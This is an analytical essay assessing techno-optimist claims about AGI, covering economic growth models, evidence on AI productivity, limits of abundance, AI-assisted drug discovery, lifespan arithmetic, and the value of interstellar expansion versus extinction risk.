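Much of the model's predicted growth rate depends on how quickly it assumes tasks are automated. At its default elasticity of about 0.6, the bottleneck formula gives a 2.5-fold rise in output when 30% of tasks become free. That is growth of 20% a year if spread over five years, but less than 5% a year over twenty. Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's timing. Its default settings have the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely.

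The default settings also imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres. Either investors are missing a huge opportunity or the model leaves out something they can see. It may leave out the need for robots, since Epoch AI assumes that software can replace people at every task without extra equipment. It may also be wrong to assume that enough computing power will eventually automate everything. But the model also omits technical progress outside AI, which would raise growth. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges these gaps, and Epoch AI recommends using the results as a rough description of how automation might work.

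The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. They attribute around half of past economic growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

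Gains of this kind build up slowly. With an advantage of 3 points a year, a machine that is as good as a person today will be about a third better in ten years and more than four times as good in fifty. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, takes from the paper a forecast that AI will make output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. In a much faster scenario, which assumes that every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, objects that this is still too slow and forecasts at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

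Jones and Tonetti have better evidence than Epoch AI for how automation has worked so far, though they mark their numbers as preliminary. Their evidence is weaker for AGI, because past machines each took over a few tasks and took decades to spread. But their main point doesn't depend on the historical rate. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up a great deal only after machines take over the vast majority of the "weak links", his term for tasks that hold back the rest. The bottleneck formula supports this, but Potlogea and Ho report that in Epoch AI's model, even much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration.

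### Acemoglu's low estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would take over within ten years by the average cost saving on each.

He took from other researchers an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the American economy, and another that automation would pay for itself within a decade in 23% of those. Multiplying them gives 4.6% of tasks. Experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs, and labour made up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving was about 14.4%. The gain in productivity over the decade was therefore

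0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%.

Every input to the calculation is now out of date. The 27% was the average from two experiments with the tools of 2020 to 2023, one on customer support and one on office writing. The 23% came from a study of computer vision in which each company had to pay for its own specialised system. A company can now rent a general model that can read images, write software and answer customers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel repeated the calculation later in 2024 with other published estimates. Their median gain was 0.68 percentage points *a year*, about ten times the original estimate, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24.

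Acemoglu's method works only for small changes, so updating its inputs wouldn't produce a forecast for AGI. If AI did every task at no cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of about 54%, which is labour's share of costs. Acemoglu also deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up science. His estimate was a reasonable answer to a question about the chatbots of 2024, but it doesn't show that AGI would be worth less than 1% of output, and citing it for that claim is a mistake.

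### What AI has done to productivity so far

Randomised trials give the clearest evidence about individual tasks, but they go out of date quickly. In early 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. By February 2026, METR estimated that programmers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI. The uncertainty range included no effect, but many programmers had refused to do tasks without AI, which probably hid some of the gain.

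Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

A bottleneck would produce this pattern. If coding was about 36% of the original work, making it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before would raise releases by 30%. People still had to decide what to build, test it and fix what went wrong. An AGI could do most of those tasks as well, so the gap between coding and releases is evidence about today's tools more than about AGI. The downloads are harder to attribute to the limits of today's tools, because more capable AI could write and test many more apps but would not give people more time to use them.

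Companies report a similar gap. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The figures are self-reported, and managers may not know what caused a change in profit. Profit is also a poor measure of abundance, because competition can force companies to pass the whole gain to customers as lower prices, as Andreessen expects.

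Output per hour across the American economy grew by about 1.5% a year between 2005 and 2019, and by roughly 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI may have contributed to the faster growth, but so may the unusual labour market after the pandemic, and productivity grew just as fast around 2000 without AI. Official statistics also leave out much of the benefit of free services, such as medical advice from a chatbot.

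A techno-optimist can fairly reply that it is too early to look for AI's economic effects. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but productivity jumped only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around them. The evidence so far counts against the claim that existing AI has already transformed the economy, but it can't rule out explosive growth under AGI, because in every case it covers, people still do the tasks that slow down the rest.

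### What would stay scarce

A fourfold rise in output would be wonderful, but it would not be radical abundance. World output per person is around $25,000 a year, adjusted for price differences between countries. Four times that, shared equally, would give everyone slightly more than the current American average, and many Americans still want things they can't afford.

Keynes made almost exactly this forecast in 1930, predicting that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and work about 15 hours a week. Incomes in Britain and America have since risen roughly fivefold, but most people still work full time. Keynes distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have, such as hunger, from needs they feel only in comparison with others. Cheap production can satisfy only the first kind.

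Status is the obvious example. Only one family can have the best house on the street, and a famous university that admitted everyone would no longer be exclusive. In a survey at Harvard that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published in 1998, about half the respondents said they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. People may choose differently with real money, but if they care even partly about earning more than others, growth that raises everyone's income can't satisfy that preference.

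Human attention is also limited. The chess program Stockfish is free and plays better than any person, but people still pay to watch grandmasters. Many will probably also want a human nurse or teacher, however good the machines become. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this preference would slow growth much, since AI able to do nearly any job would satisfy most customers. They may be right about accountants, but people value care and companionship partly because another person is giving up time to provide them.

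Land is scarce mainly in the places where people most want to live. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land, which leaves plenty of room for growth, but most people who want a flat in central London don't want one in the Scottish Highlands. Machines could help by building taller towers and faster trains. They still couldn't put everyone within walking distance of the same park, and richer buyers would bid up the price of the homes near it.

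Energy is the least worrying of the four. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold before it required all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Waste heat would set a lower limit, as with Andreessen's energy target. A hundredfold increase from nuclear power would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. That much energy would still be enough for a very rich world, particularly if machines also become more efficient.

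Ending hunger and making medicine cheap matter far more than anyone's view of a park, and none of this is an objection to them. Andreessen partly agrees that abundance has limits. In his June 2023 essay, he wrote that human wants are endless and that markets bring people closer to everything they could want "but never all the way there". A few paragraphs later, however, he described full automation as a spiral up to "a material utopia".

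### Prices near zero and growth of 100% a year

In the same a16z essay, Andreessen argued that if machines replaced all existing human labour, the prices of existing goods and services would fall "to virtually zero". Two years later, he predicted "hyper-deflation", in which things that once cost $100 would sell for a penny (Fortune, 2025).

For software, translation and legal advice, this is plausible, since labour is nearly the whole cost and a computer can make another copy for almost nothing. Physical goods also contain scarce resources. Suppose that 5% of the price of a $100 chair ultimately pays for the use of land and for timber and metal that nobody can make more cheaply. Free labour could then bring the price down to about $5, a twentieth of what it was. It could reach a penny only if those resources also became 500 times cheaper, and a rich population would be competing for them.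 (Prices in dollars also depend on the central bank, which could print enough money to keep them from falling. What matters is how much people can buy with their incomes, and that depends partly on who owns the machines.)

Andreessen's figure of 100% annual growth is less well sourced. Hagy (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein, Oppenheimer*, attributed it to him without giving a source. Three months earlier, Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says A.I. could eliminate the need for labor*, had reported it from a podcast, apparently *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Webb, Andreessen and colleagues, 2023). Shin paraphrased the figure rather than quoting it, and included conditions that Hagy mentioned only as a dream of a "laborless paradise". In Shin's account, American growth could reach 100% a year in an ideal case, if AGI were applied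 effectively throughout the economy and everyone shared the benefits. Andreessen added that legal barriers would probably slow things down.

An economy that doubled every year would be extreme even as an ideal case. The fastest growth Epoch AI reports from its model is about 60% a year, and China's economy never grew much faster than 15% a year during its long boom after 1978. After a decade of doubling, an economy would be about 1,000 times larger. Its factories and power stations would have to multiply at roughly the same rate, but a chip factory takes around three years to build. A single year of 100% growth is easier to imagine. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would happen if the share of tasks that people still do fell by 29% in that year, say from 10% to about 7%.

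The legal barriers may matter more than the growth rate. Andreessen's three resistant sectors (housing, education and health care) make up more than a third of American spending. If the law kept AI out of a third of the economy and everything else became free, output would triple if people could not substitute between goods, and rise ninefold if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5. Even with that much growth, rents might not fall.

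## Whether AI would cure most diseases

Medicine is probably the most attractive part of premise 1, since many people would give up a great deal of economic growth for a cure for cancer. But techno-optimists use similar words for very different promises, some of which would take much more than an intelligent machine to fulfill.

### What the forecasters promise

Amodei is more specific than Andreessen, who gives no date for "curing all diseases" and no list of them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He reasons that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He expects doctors to prevent or treat nearly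 all natural infectious diseases, reduce cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan to 150. He admits that he used no rigorous method to make this list.

Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He told CBS News that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, but on the same programme he also said, more cautiously, "one day maybe we can cure all disease", according to VentureBeat. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company owned by Google's parent, and has said that simulation could make finding drugs "1,000 times more efficient", according to Fortune (2026).

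Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest assumption, that superintelligence would cure all diseases and rejuvenate people until everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live about 1,400 years on average. He calls this assumption conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents.

Designing drugs faster mainly requires better software and some laboratory work. Amodei's forecast also requires clinical trials to take about a year instead of many years. Bostrom's requires a treatment that reverses ageing, and nobody knows how to reverse ageing in people.

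### From a target to an approved drug

Drug developers usually start with a target, typically a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, then refine it into a candidate drug. Developers check it for toxicity in cells and animals. In phase 1, doctors give it to a few dozen people, mainly to see whether it is safe. In phase 2, they look for the right dose and for signs that the drug works in patients. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing drug in hundreds or thousands of people, and a regulator then reviews the results.

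Steven Paul and colleagues (2010), most of them at the drug company Eli Lilly, estimated how long each stage takes and how many drugs pass it:

| Stage | Typical years | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| From target to candidate | 4.5 | 51% |
| Toxicity in cells and animals | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 91% |
| Total | 13.5 | 4% |

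AI helps most with the first row. Some programs predict protein shapes, which lets chemists see where a molecule might attach, and others propose molecules that would fit. Adaptyv, a company that tests proteins in an automated laboratory, found that Anthropic's models matched or exceeded human experts on many protein-design tasks. AI can also help plan trials and find patients for them. But if a drug damages the liver only after six months of use, doctors won't see the damage until someone has taken it for six months.

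If AI made the first stage instant, the total would fall by a third, from 13.5 years to 9. Hassabis told CBS that designing one drug takes ten years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or weeks. But testing takes up most of the years between target and patient, and Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025) applies his forecast only to discovery.

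AI could do more good by reducing failures. On these figures, the share of drugs entering phase 1 that reach patients is

0.54 × 0.34 × 0.70 × 0.91 ≈ 12%.

KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report from October 2026, gives the same 12% and adds that it has changed little in decades. If AI doubled the phase 2 success rate to 68%, companies would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of first trials, though each drug would still take nine years after its discovery. Doubling the phase 2 rate would be hard, because many drugs fail there when their target turns out to matter less in patients than it did in mice, and designing a better molecule for the same target doesn't fix that.

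### Results from patients

The best-known trial of a drug that AI helped design from the start is that of rentosertib. The drug company Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI to identify the target, a protein called TNIK, and to propose the molecule. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, the company went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years.

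Zuojun Xu and colleagues published the phase 2a results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, with about 18 patients in each group. They mainly studied safety but also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6), according to the medical news site AJMC. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

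The average gain exceeded the threshold of about 80 ml that doctors usually set for a change patients can notice. But the difference between the two groups matters more, and it was 118.7 ml. If the groups are independent, the published intervals imply a 95% interval of roughly −11 to 249 ml for that difference, so chance could explain it. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico’s AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* reported in 2024 that the company's first announcement gave a fall of 62.3 ml for the placebo group, which made the drug look better than the later published figure does.

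Rentosertib, a drug that AI helped find in a year and a half, first entered human trials around the start of 2022. A phase 3 trial began in September 2026, with 320 patients, 52 weeks of treatment and results due around the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). If all goes to plan, human testing will have taken about eight years.

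Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) were the first to count how often AI-discovered drugs succeed in clinical trials. In phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the industry average. In phase 2, four of ten did, about the usual rate. With only ten drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a later phase 2 figure of 45% for biotech companies built around AI, against 29% for the whole industry. Much of that apparent advantage comes from the lower industry benchmark, since 45% is only slightly above the 40% that Jayatunga found. Companies can also raise their success rate by choosing targets that other drugs have already proved. City News Service reports that Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, said AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher success rate because too few had finished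 late-stage trials.

The strongest phase 3 results so far come from zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda bought for $4 billion. In one randomised trial with 1,108 participants, about 30% had completely clear skin by week 16, and the drug beat both a placebo and an older pill, RTTNews reports. In June 2026, Takeda announced results from a direct comparison with Sotyktu, a newer rival. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu, according to *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* (2026), a BioSpace report reposted by Awesome Capital.

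These large, convincing trials show that software can help chemists make a much better molecule. But BioSpace's description of the drug as "designed with AI" gives AI too much credit, since its designers also relied heavily on physics-based simulations. Sotyktu had already shown that the drug's target, a protein called TYK2, was a good one. Patients have to keep taking the pill, so it is not a cure. Specialised software, far short of AGI, helped produce both this drug and rentosertib.

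Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, noted in February that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any AI-discovered drug. Hassabis first expected drugs from his own company, Isomorphic Labs, to be in clinical trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026, as CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reported. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding in November, some of it from Andreessen's firm, it said its first drugs were still on their way to trials. A one-year delay is normal in this industry, but it is a poor sign for a forecast that disease might end within ten years.

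### The disputed enzyme discovery

Amodei's forecast relies more on general techniques such as CRISPR than on individual drugs. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced what it considered an early example. About 950 AI agents had spent 21 hours searching a database of more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the agents picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR as a repeating pattern, and Amodei wrote that the new system might be a way to edit genes.

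Nobody has shown that it can. Anthropic's researchers don't yet know what the system does, and they have not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme and claims only to have discovered the pattern beside it.

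Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. He told the New York Times that his group had studied the enzymes for four years and found the associated RNA molecules more than a year earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). His group hadn't published this work, but he and his colleagues had regularly used Anthropic's model, Claude, for the previous three years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes. He fears that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no published description of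 the system.

No public evidence shows that Anthropic used Mestre's work. An independent auditor with access to the training data could check, and Anthropic could publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. If the company is right, the agents took less than a day to find something that a specialist group also considered important, which would be good evidence that AI can speed up this kind of search. The episode would be evidence of very little if Mestre's drafts did reach the model. Even an independent discovery would be only a first step. Biologists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012, but regulators didn't approve the first treatment based on it until late 2023.

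### Why curing cancer would add about three years

Even if all this went well and AI cured one disease after another, lifespans would increase much less than one might expect, because a person who survives one disease of old age soon develops another. An 85-year-old cured of cancer, for example, still has an aging heart, arteries and brain.

In 1825, the actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adults' chance of dying rises exponentially with age. In rich countries it now doubles about every eight years. If doctors prevented a fraction *f* of deaths at every age, each adult would have the death rate of someone younger by

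8 × log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) years,

and would live longer by about the same amount. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths, so a complete cure would add about 8 × log₂(1.25) ≈ 2.6 years.

Jay Olshansky, Bruce Carnes and Christine Cassel (1990) calculated from American life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age, that eliminating cancer would add about three years to life expectancy at birth. Eliminating heart disease, other circulatory diseases and diabetes as well would bring the total gain to about 15 years.

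The three-year gain is an average over everyone, including the four-fifths who would have died of something else. The people who would have died of cancer would gain about 15 years each, and many would avoid a painful death. So curing cancer would be one of the best things anyone has ever done, even though it would not give people very long lives.

The same formula shows what a much longer life would take:

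| Deaths prevented at every age | Years added | Life expectancy, starting from 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 | 83 |
| 50% | 8 | 88 |
| 90% | 27 | 107 |
| 99.8% | about 70 | about 150 |

To reach Amodei's figure of a 150-year lifespan by curing diseases alone, doctors would have to prevent about 429 of every 430 deaths that now happen at each age. Bostrom also considers a case in which ageing remains untreated and people gain only 20 years, which would still require preventing about 82% of deaths at each age.

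Slowing ageing is far more effective because it makes all these diseases less likely. If people aged at half the normal rate from 30 onwards, their death rate would double every 16 years instead of every eight, and life expectancy would rise to about 114. Halving the rate of ageing would therefore lengthen life more than curing nine-tenths of everything that kills people. For people to live many centuries, doctors would have to stop ageing almost completely or keep reversing it.

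Amodei expects treatments that slow ageing as well as cures for diseases. He argues that a lifespan of 150 would be "on trend", since life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century. But he concedes that much of that rise came from preventing the deaths of children. A child who survives diphtheria can expect another 60 or 70 years, while very old people gain much less from any one cure, so the trend gives little reason to expect another doubling.

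### The state of ageing research

No one has yet proved that any treatment slows ageing in people, but the evidence from animals is better. David Harrison and colleagues (2009) gave the drug rapamycin to mice at an age roughly equivalent to 60 in humans. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% for females and 9% for males. Amodei points out that some drugs have increased the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years, so the human limit doesn't apply to all animals.

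Results are harder to get in animals that live longer. In the late 1980s, two American groups began feeding monkeys about 30% less than usual to see whether they would live longer. The group in Wisconsin found that they did, but the group at the National Institute on Aging found no clear benefit. The groups had used different diets and different control groups, and the conflict between their results became clear only after more than 20 years.

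Human trials have mostly been short. In one, 220 healthy adults took part for two years, and those assigned to eat less cut their calories by about 12%. By one measure based on chemical changes to DNA, they aged 2 to 3% more slowly, but two other measures showed no effect. A larger trial, TAME, would give the diabetes drug metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years, to test whether the drug delays several diseases at once. Its organisers have spent years trying to raise the money, because metformin is cheap and long off patent, so drug companies have little reason to fund the trial. More intelligence would not solve this funding shortage, which a modest grant would cover.

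### Whether trials could go faster

If trials took as long as they do today, a drug that AI designed on its first day would reach patients about nine years later, near the end of the 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast. Most candidates would have failed by then, leaving almost no time for second attempts. His forecast therefore depends heavily on much faster trials.

Amodei's best argument is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs only about a ninth as many. He cites the mRNA vaccines against Covid, which he says won approval in nine months and could arguably have done so in two. But those trials also finished quickly because infections were common enough that researchers soon saw who fell ill. Researchers testing whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's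 have to wait until people in the placebo group develop it.

Still, much of the delay is logistical rather than biological. The current rentosertib trial treats each patient for one year but will take more than three, mostly because doctors have to recruit patients at 47 hospitals and clinics and can't start them all at once. AI that found suitable patients faster could save more time there than a better way of designing molecules. However, Generate Biomedicines is testing an asthma antibody that it engineered with AI and that patients receive every 26 weeks. Its two phase 3 trials count asthma attacks over 52 weeks (Generate Biomedicines, 2026), and AI can't shorten that period.

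Simulation might make some trials unnecessary. BioinvestGPT, a Danish company, gave Reuters its predictions for several important drug trials before the results came out, and was right about five of the first six, KSL reports. Sharing predictions in advance is a good test, but someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time. If predictions stay this accurate over many more trials, companies could drop drugs that are likely to fail and spend the money on better ones. Regulators would need much stronger evidence before letting a simulation replace a trial.

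BioinvestGPT's one mistake also shows a difficulty with biomarkers, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. The simulation predicted success for pelacarsen, a Novartis drug that lowers a blood particle doctors associate with heart disease, but in September 2026 the company said the drug had not reduced major heart attacks or strokes. Amodei thinks reliable biomarkers may be the most important missing tool in ageing research, because they would let scientists judge a treatment in months instead of decades. But trials could be that quick only after a first, long one had shown that people whose biomarker improved also lived longer.

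Sceptics also doubt that the necessary data exist. According to City News Service, Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told a conference in Shanghai that scientists have good computer models for atoms and proteins but not for patients. A post hosted by Anthropic describes how inconsistent labels and partial genomes in biological databases mislead AI agents. Amodei replies that he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents better instruments, not AI that only analyses existing data. This is a good answer for cells, which researchers can grow by the million, but a much weaker one for long-term effects in people, because researchers have to wait for those effects to appear.

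Regulation also slows drug development, though probably less than techno-optimists often suggest. Paul's figures imply that approving every successful drug on the day its last trial ended would save a year and a half out of nine. Regulators could save more time by accepting smaller trials for drugs that work very well. In autumn 2026, American regulators announced measures to speed up trials.

Finally, a cure helps only people who can get it. Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of getting treatments to patients, because doctors generally use new drugs once they exist. That is largely true in rich countries, but tuberculosis still killed about 1.2 million people worldwide in 2024, although a six-month course of cheap antibiotics has cured most cases since the 1980s. Most of the people who died needed a diagnosis and existing drugs more than a new drug.

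## Interstellar expansion and the interests of future generations

Travel to other stars seems physically possible, but nobody knows how to build the machines it would take. Voyager 1, a probe leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres a second, would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star beyond the Sun. People who take interstellar expansion seriously therefore usually imagine a craft much lighter and faster than a crewed ship.

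### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how humanity might send a machine to every galaxy within reach. It assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task.

Each probe would carry a replicator, which would land on an asteroid or planet, build copies of itself from the rock and send them onwards. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the replicator would have a mass of 30 grams. They pointed out that an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a large tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. Their upper limit was 500 tons, taken from a cautious 1980 design.

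The energy would come from the Sun. Machines on Mercury would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine the planet and turn it into mirrors and generators in orbit. These would beam back more power for more mining. Each round would take five years, but the growth is exponential, so Mercury would be gone in about 31 years, most of it in the last four.

Electromagnetic guns would then fire the probes, which would need rockets only to slow down. In the version with fusion rockets, each probe weighs 15 tons and travels at 80% of the speed of light. Two go to each of 760 million galaxies, which takes

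1.5 × 10⁹ probes × 9 × 10²⁰ joules ≈ 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules.

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the collectors are one-third efficient and the launch guns are half efficient, about 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts reach the probes, and the launch takes about six hours. Launching 500-ton replicators instead would take 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journey.

This result depends heavily on two assumptions, the efficiency of the rocket and the amount of dust in the probe's path. The mass of a rocket rises exponentially with the speed it has to lose, so small changes in efficiency greatly change the starting mass. A fission rocket that slows 30 grams from half the speed of light must start at about 31 tons if its reactor releases 90% of the theoretically available energy, and at about 3,500 tons if it releases 50%. For the fastest probes, which travel at 99% of the speed of light,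 Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about 31 would have to set out for one to get past the dust and reach the most distant targets. With ten times as much dust, the number would be about 31 to the tenth power, or roughly 700 trillion per galaxy. They left out shields and magnetic brakes, either of which might help a good deal.

The study makes a good case that no known law of physics forbids expansion. It offers much less guidance on when expansion could start, because nobody has built a machine of any size that can copy itself from raw rock. The lack of any sign of other civilisations is also a reason for some doubt. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that civilisations in up to 388 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out five billion years ago. Intelligent life may be very rare, but expansion may also be harder in practice than in theory.

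AI would contribute a great deal to such a project. A radio signal takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star, so the replicators would have to operate without instructions, and only automated factories could take a planet apart. It is less clear that AGI would be necessary, since the 1980 design needed only basic AI.

No amount of intelligence would make anything travel faster than light. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so nobody alive today would see a probe arrive there, even with a lifespan of 1,400 years. Ord (2021) adds in *The Edges of Our Universe* that such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. The travellers would probably be machines, which might or might not create people on arrival.

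### The cost of a year's delay

Expansion could still look like the best reason anyone has to hurry, because so many people might live in a settled universe. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to count them. He took about 10¹³ stars in our supercluster of galaxies, and an estimate that computers built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. If a human brain performs 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run

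10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every year of delay costs about 10³⁶ lives. With ten billion ordinary humans around each star and no simulations, the loss is still about 10²¹ lives a year, which makes Andreessen's hoped-for population of 50 billion look tiny.

Yet Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should care far more about safety than speed. He argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

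To see why, let *V* be the value of one year of a settled universe, and *T* the number of years it could last. A delay of *D* years loses *D* × *V*, and extinction loses *T* × *V*. The earlier test for haste, in which Δ*p* is the extra risk from not waiting, then becomes

*D* × *V* > Δ*p* × *T* × *V*, or Δ*p* < *D*/*T*.

*V* cancels out because the enormous number of lives makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion, so only the two lengths of time matter. Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years, a percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as a delay of 10 million years. Someone who wants AGI ten years sooner for the sake of interstellar expansion would have to show that hurrying raises the chance of extinction by less than one in 100 million, and nobody can estimate the danger anywhere near that precisely.

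Ord reaches a similar answer using astronomy. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep moving beyond the reach of even a signal travelling at the speed of light. The region we can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year a year. Its volume therefore falls by roughly one part in five billion annually, or about three of its 20 billion galaxies.

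| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0000002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

On these figures, a percentage point of risk is worth about 50 million years. Waiting could even increase the number of galaxies people reach. In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations, fission probes reach 116 million galaxies and fusion probes 762 million, so a civilisation that spent a million years learning to build fusion rockets would come out far ahead. (They count only bright galaxies, which is partly why their totals are lower than Ord's.)

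Ord assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration of the universe's expansion, stays constant. In 2025, astronomers on the DESI galaxy survey reported hints that dark energy is weakening. If they are right, galaxies may stay within reach for longer, and there is even less reason to hurry.

A better reply for the techno-optimist is that waiting is dangerous too. Suppose nuclear war, engineered viruses and other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and a well-behaved superintelligence would remove them. A ten-year delay would then add about one percentage point of risk, so it would be worthwhile only if it made AI safer by more than that. In a 2020 paper that Bostrom summarises, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the related argument that faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raised near-term risk, because people would sooner be rich enough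 to spend heavily on safety. This is a serious case for speed, but it depends on which path is safer, and the number of galaxies doesn't affect that.

### People who may never exist

Bostrom counts it as a loss when possible people never come to exist. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, so on that view it is not a loss. A couple who decide not to have a child haven't harmed that child, however happy it would have been, and it is hard to see why repeating the same choice 10³⁶ times would make it a tragedy.

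Extinction would still be terrible on the person-affecting view, because it would kill everyone alive. Bostrom put that loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people then living, which he thought comparable to poverty or disease. He added that some of them might live long enough to enjoy the settled universe, if technology arrived in time to save them from old age. Someone who holds this view therefore has to weigh that hope against the risk of extinction, and may well favour faster development than a utilitarian would. Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence addresses this version of the problem and leaves future generations for later work.

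The person-affecting view removes most of the case for caution that rests on future people, but it also removes those people from the case for haste. A techno-optimist who counts trillions of unborn people among the benefits of AI must also count them when assessing the harm of extinction.

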